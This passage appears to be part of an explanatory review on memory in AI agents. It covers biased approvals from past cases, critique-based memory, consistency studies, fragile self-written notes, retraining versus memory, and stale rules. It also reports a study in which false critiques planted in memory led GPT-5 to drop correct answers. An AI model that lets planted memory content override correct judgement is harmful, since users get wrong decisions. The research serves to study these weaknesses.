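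The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect to the decisions. When the researchers left out the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved 26.2 points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. A plausible reason is contrast, since a customer who played for three hours looks worse beside customers who all played for less than two. The effect was about as large on requests that human reviewers would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have denied (23.3), so it wasn't a correction towards the right answer.

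How closely the past cases matched the current request made a large difference. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions moved approval by 9 points instead of 43, but their facts still moved it by 22 points in the wrong direction. A poorly matched past case may therefore give little guidance yet still distort the decision. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists controlling how much past episodes influence an agent's reasoning as an open problem in the field.

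Storing the reason for a verdict may help. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven sets of questions. For each training question, the model answered, saw the correct answer and wrote a critique of its response. In the tests, it could consult the five most similar past questions, a general summary of all the critiques, or both.

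| What the model could consult | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similar cases with correct answers | 3.5 points |
| Similar cases with critiques | 7.6 points |
| General summary only | 3.7 points |
| Similar cases with critiques, and the summary | 8.1 points |

The combination did best, as expected from Lin's approach, and the reasons helped more than the answers alone. The gains were largest when the models had to predict a particular person's taste in films, books or games, which, like a customer's unwritten policy, they couldn't have learned in training. Memory helped least with technical medical statements, because knowing one medical fact rarely helps with another.

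Hassell and colleagues also had the models write critiques defending a wrong answer to the question they were about to be asked. GPT-5 answered 81.6% of one set of sorting problems correctly without help, but only 26.0% with the false critiques. This test is extreme, since a stored case would normally concern a different question, but it shows that a capable model may abandon a right answer when its memory contradicts that answer.

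### Does memory make agents more consistent?

Controlled studies of agent memory mostly measure accuracy. Hassell and colleagues don't report how often repeated runs agree, so their results can't confirm Lin's. Bi, Hu and Nasir work at Altrina, which sells an agent that operates websites. In *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025), they report that the agent's "reliability" rose from 74.5% to 79.0%, averaged over five models, when they gave it a memory of past actions and their results. They define reliability as the success rate over five attempts, counting only tasks that the agent solved at least once. The agent may also have become more consistent, but this figure doesn't measure consistency.

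*SubtleMemory* (2026) compares individual answers. Six memory systems each stored conversations, retrieved from them and answered questions in two complete runs. The evaluation measured agreement between the two runs on each question, with and without a correction for chance. Overall accuracy changed by 0.85 percentage points on average and 1.59 at most, but many answers can change while accuracy stays the same. The repeated runs didn't include an agent without memory, so they can't show whether memory makes an agent more consistent.

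Memory can also make results more variable when an agent writes it without human review. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) tested two methods in which an agent writes notes after each web task and consults them during later ones. The researchers ran each experiment three times from the beginning. In 17 of 24 comparisons, the success rate varied more between runs with memory than without. With one of the methods, the gap between the best and worst runs on 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points. The individual figures are rough because each comparison rests on only three runs. They also measure average success rather than whether the runs agreed on each task.

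The researchers traced some of the variation to flawed methods that the agent stored in memory and reused. When a map site failed to load, for example, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent stored the formula. The earlier it did so, the more often it used the formula. One lucky answer early in a run could therefore affect many later tasks, while another run might never store the formula at all.

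The order of the tasks mattered too. In the benchmark's usual order, which begins with easier tasks, the better memory method raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. In one random order, the rate fell to 49.8%. Giving the agent clearer information when it wrote its notes, including how the benchmark graded each task, raised the rate to 52.7%, still below the rate without memory.

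Lin's system differs because people supply the verdicts. Ye and colleagues told the memory-writing model whether each task had succeeded, but the model had to work out why. Their results are a reason for caution about letting an agent write its own rules, but they don't directly contradict Lin's.

### Stored memory or new weights

Continual learning means using new cases to improve a system after deployment, either by changing the model's weights or adding to the system's memory. Lin proposes memory mainly because retraining is expensive, though she doesn't compare the costs. A person can add a rule in minutes, and the agent can use it on the next alert. Con-RAG, by contrast, retrained the whole model on eight GPUs. Retraining also requires access to the weights, which companies don't release for many commercial models. If customers have different policies, a developer can keep a separate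 memory for each customer and use the same model for all of them.

Memory adds work to every case, because the agent has to search it and read the results. Writing the memory can also take a lot of computation. In Hassell and colleagues' study, GPT-5 used an average of 5,577 tokens per training question to produce the critiques. The critiques later offset some of this, because models that reason before answering used about 32% fewer tokens with them than when they saw past cases without critiques.

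Training a model on new cases can damage unrelated abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist wrong suggestions. When the training answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, Gemini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When Gemini supplied its own answers, accuracy fell only to 89.1%. Retraining therefore doesn't have to cause serious forgetting, but the quality of the training answers matters a great deal. These results come from a single round of training, so they don't show what would happen if a company retrained its model every month on newly disputed cases.

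Storing rules in memory doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting a bad rule removes its influence on later decisions. But the agent may still fail to detect that a rule is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar problem with personal facts. The benchmark has 400 situations in which new information makes an old memory invalid without directly contradicting it. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant that relies only on the older memory might still recommend a bike route. The best system answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, and systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it.

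Policy rules can become outdated in the same way. Suppose a customer treats failed password sprays as benign because every account requires a second proof of identity. If the company later drops that requirement for some accounts, the rule may no longer be safe, even though nobody mentioned password sprays when making the change. Retraining has the same weakness. Irpan and colleagues note that a fixed set of training answers becomes obsolete when the developer's guidelines change, so the developer has to produce new answers and train again.

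A wrong or outdated ruling is especially hard to find in a system that checks for disagreement. Once the ruling is in memory, the agent may apply it to every similar alert and give the same verdict each time, so the loop does not send those alerts back to a person. A company can catch such errors by having people check a random sample of the alerts on which the agent's answers agree. If the company also records which past case or rule each verdict relied on, then when a reviewer overturns a ruling, it can find and reconsider the other alerts that depended on it.
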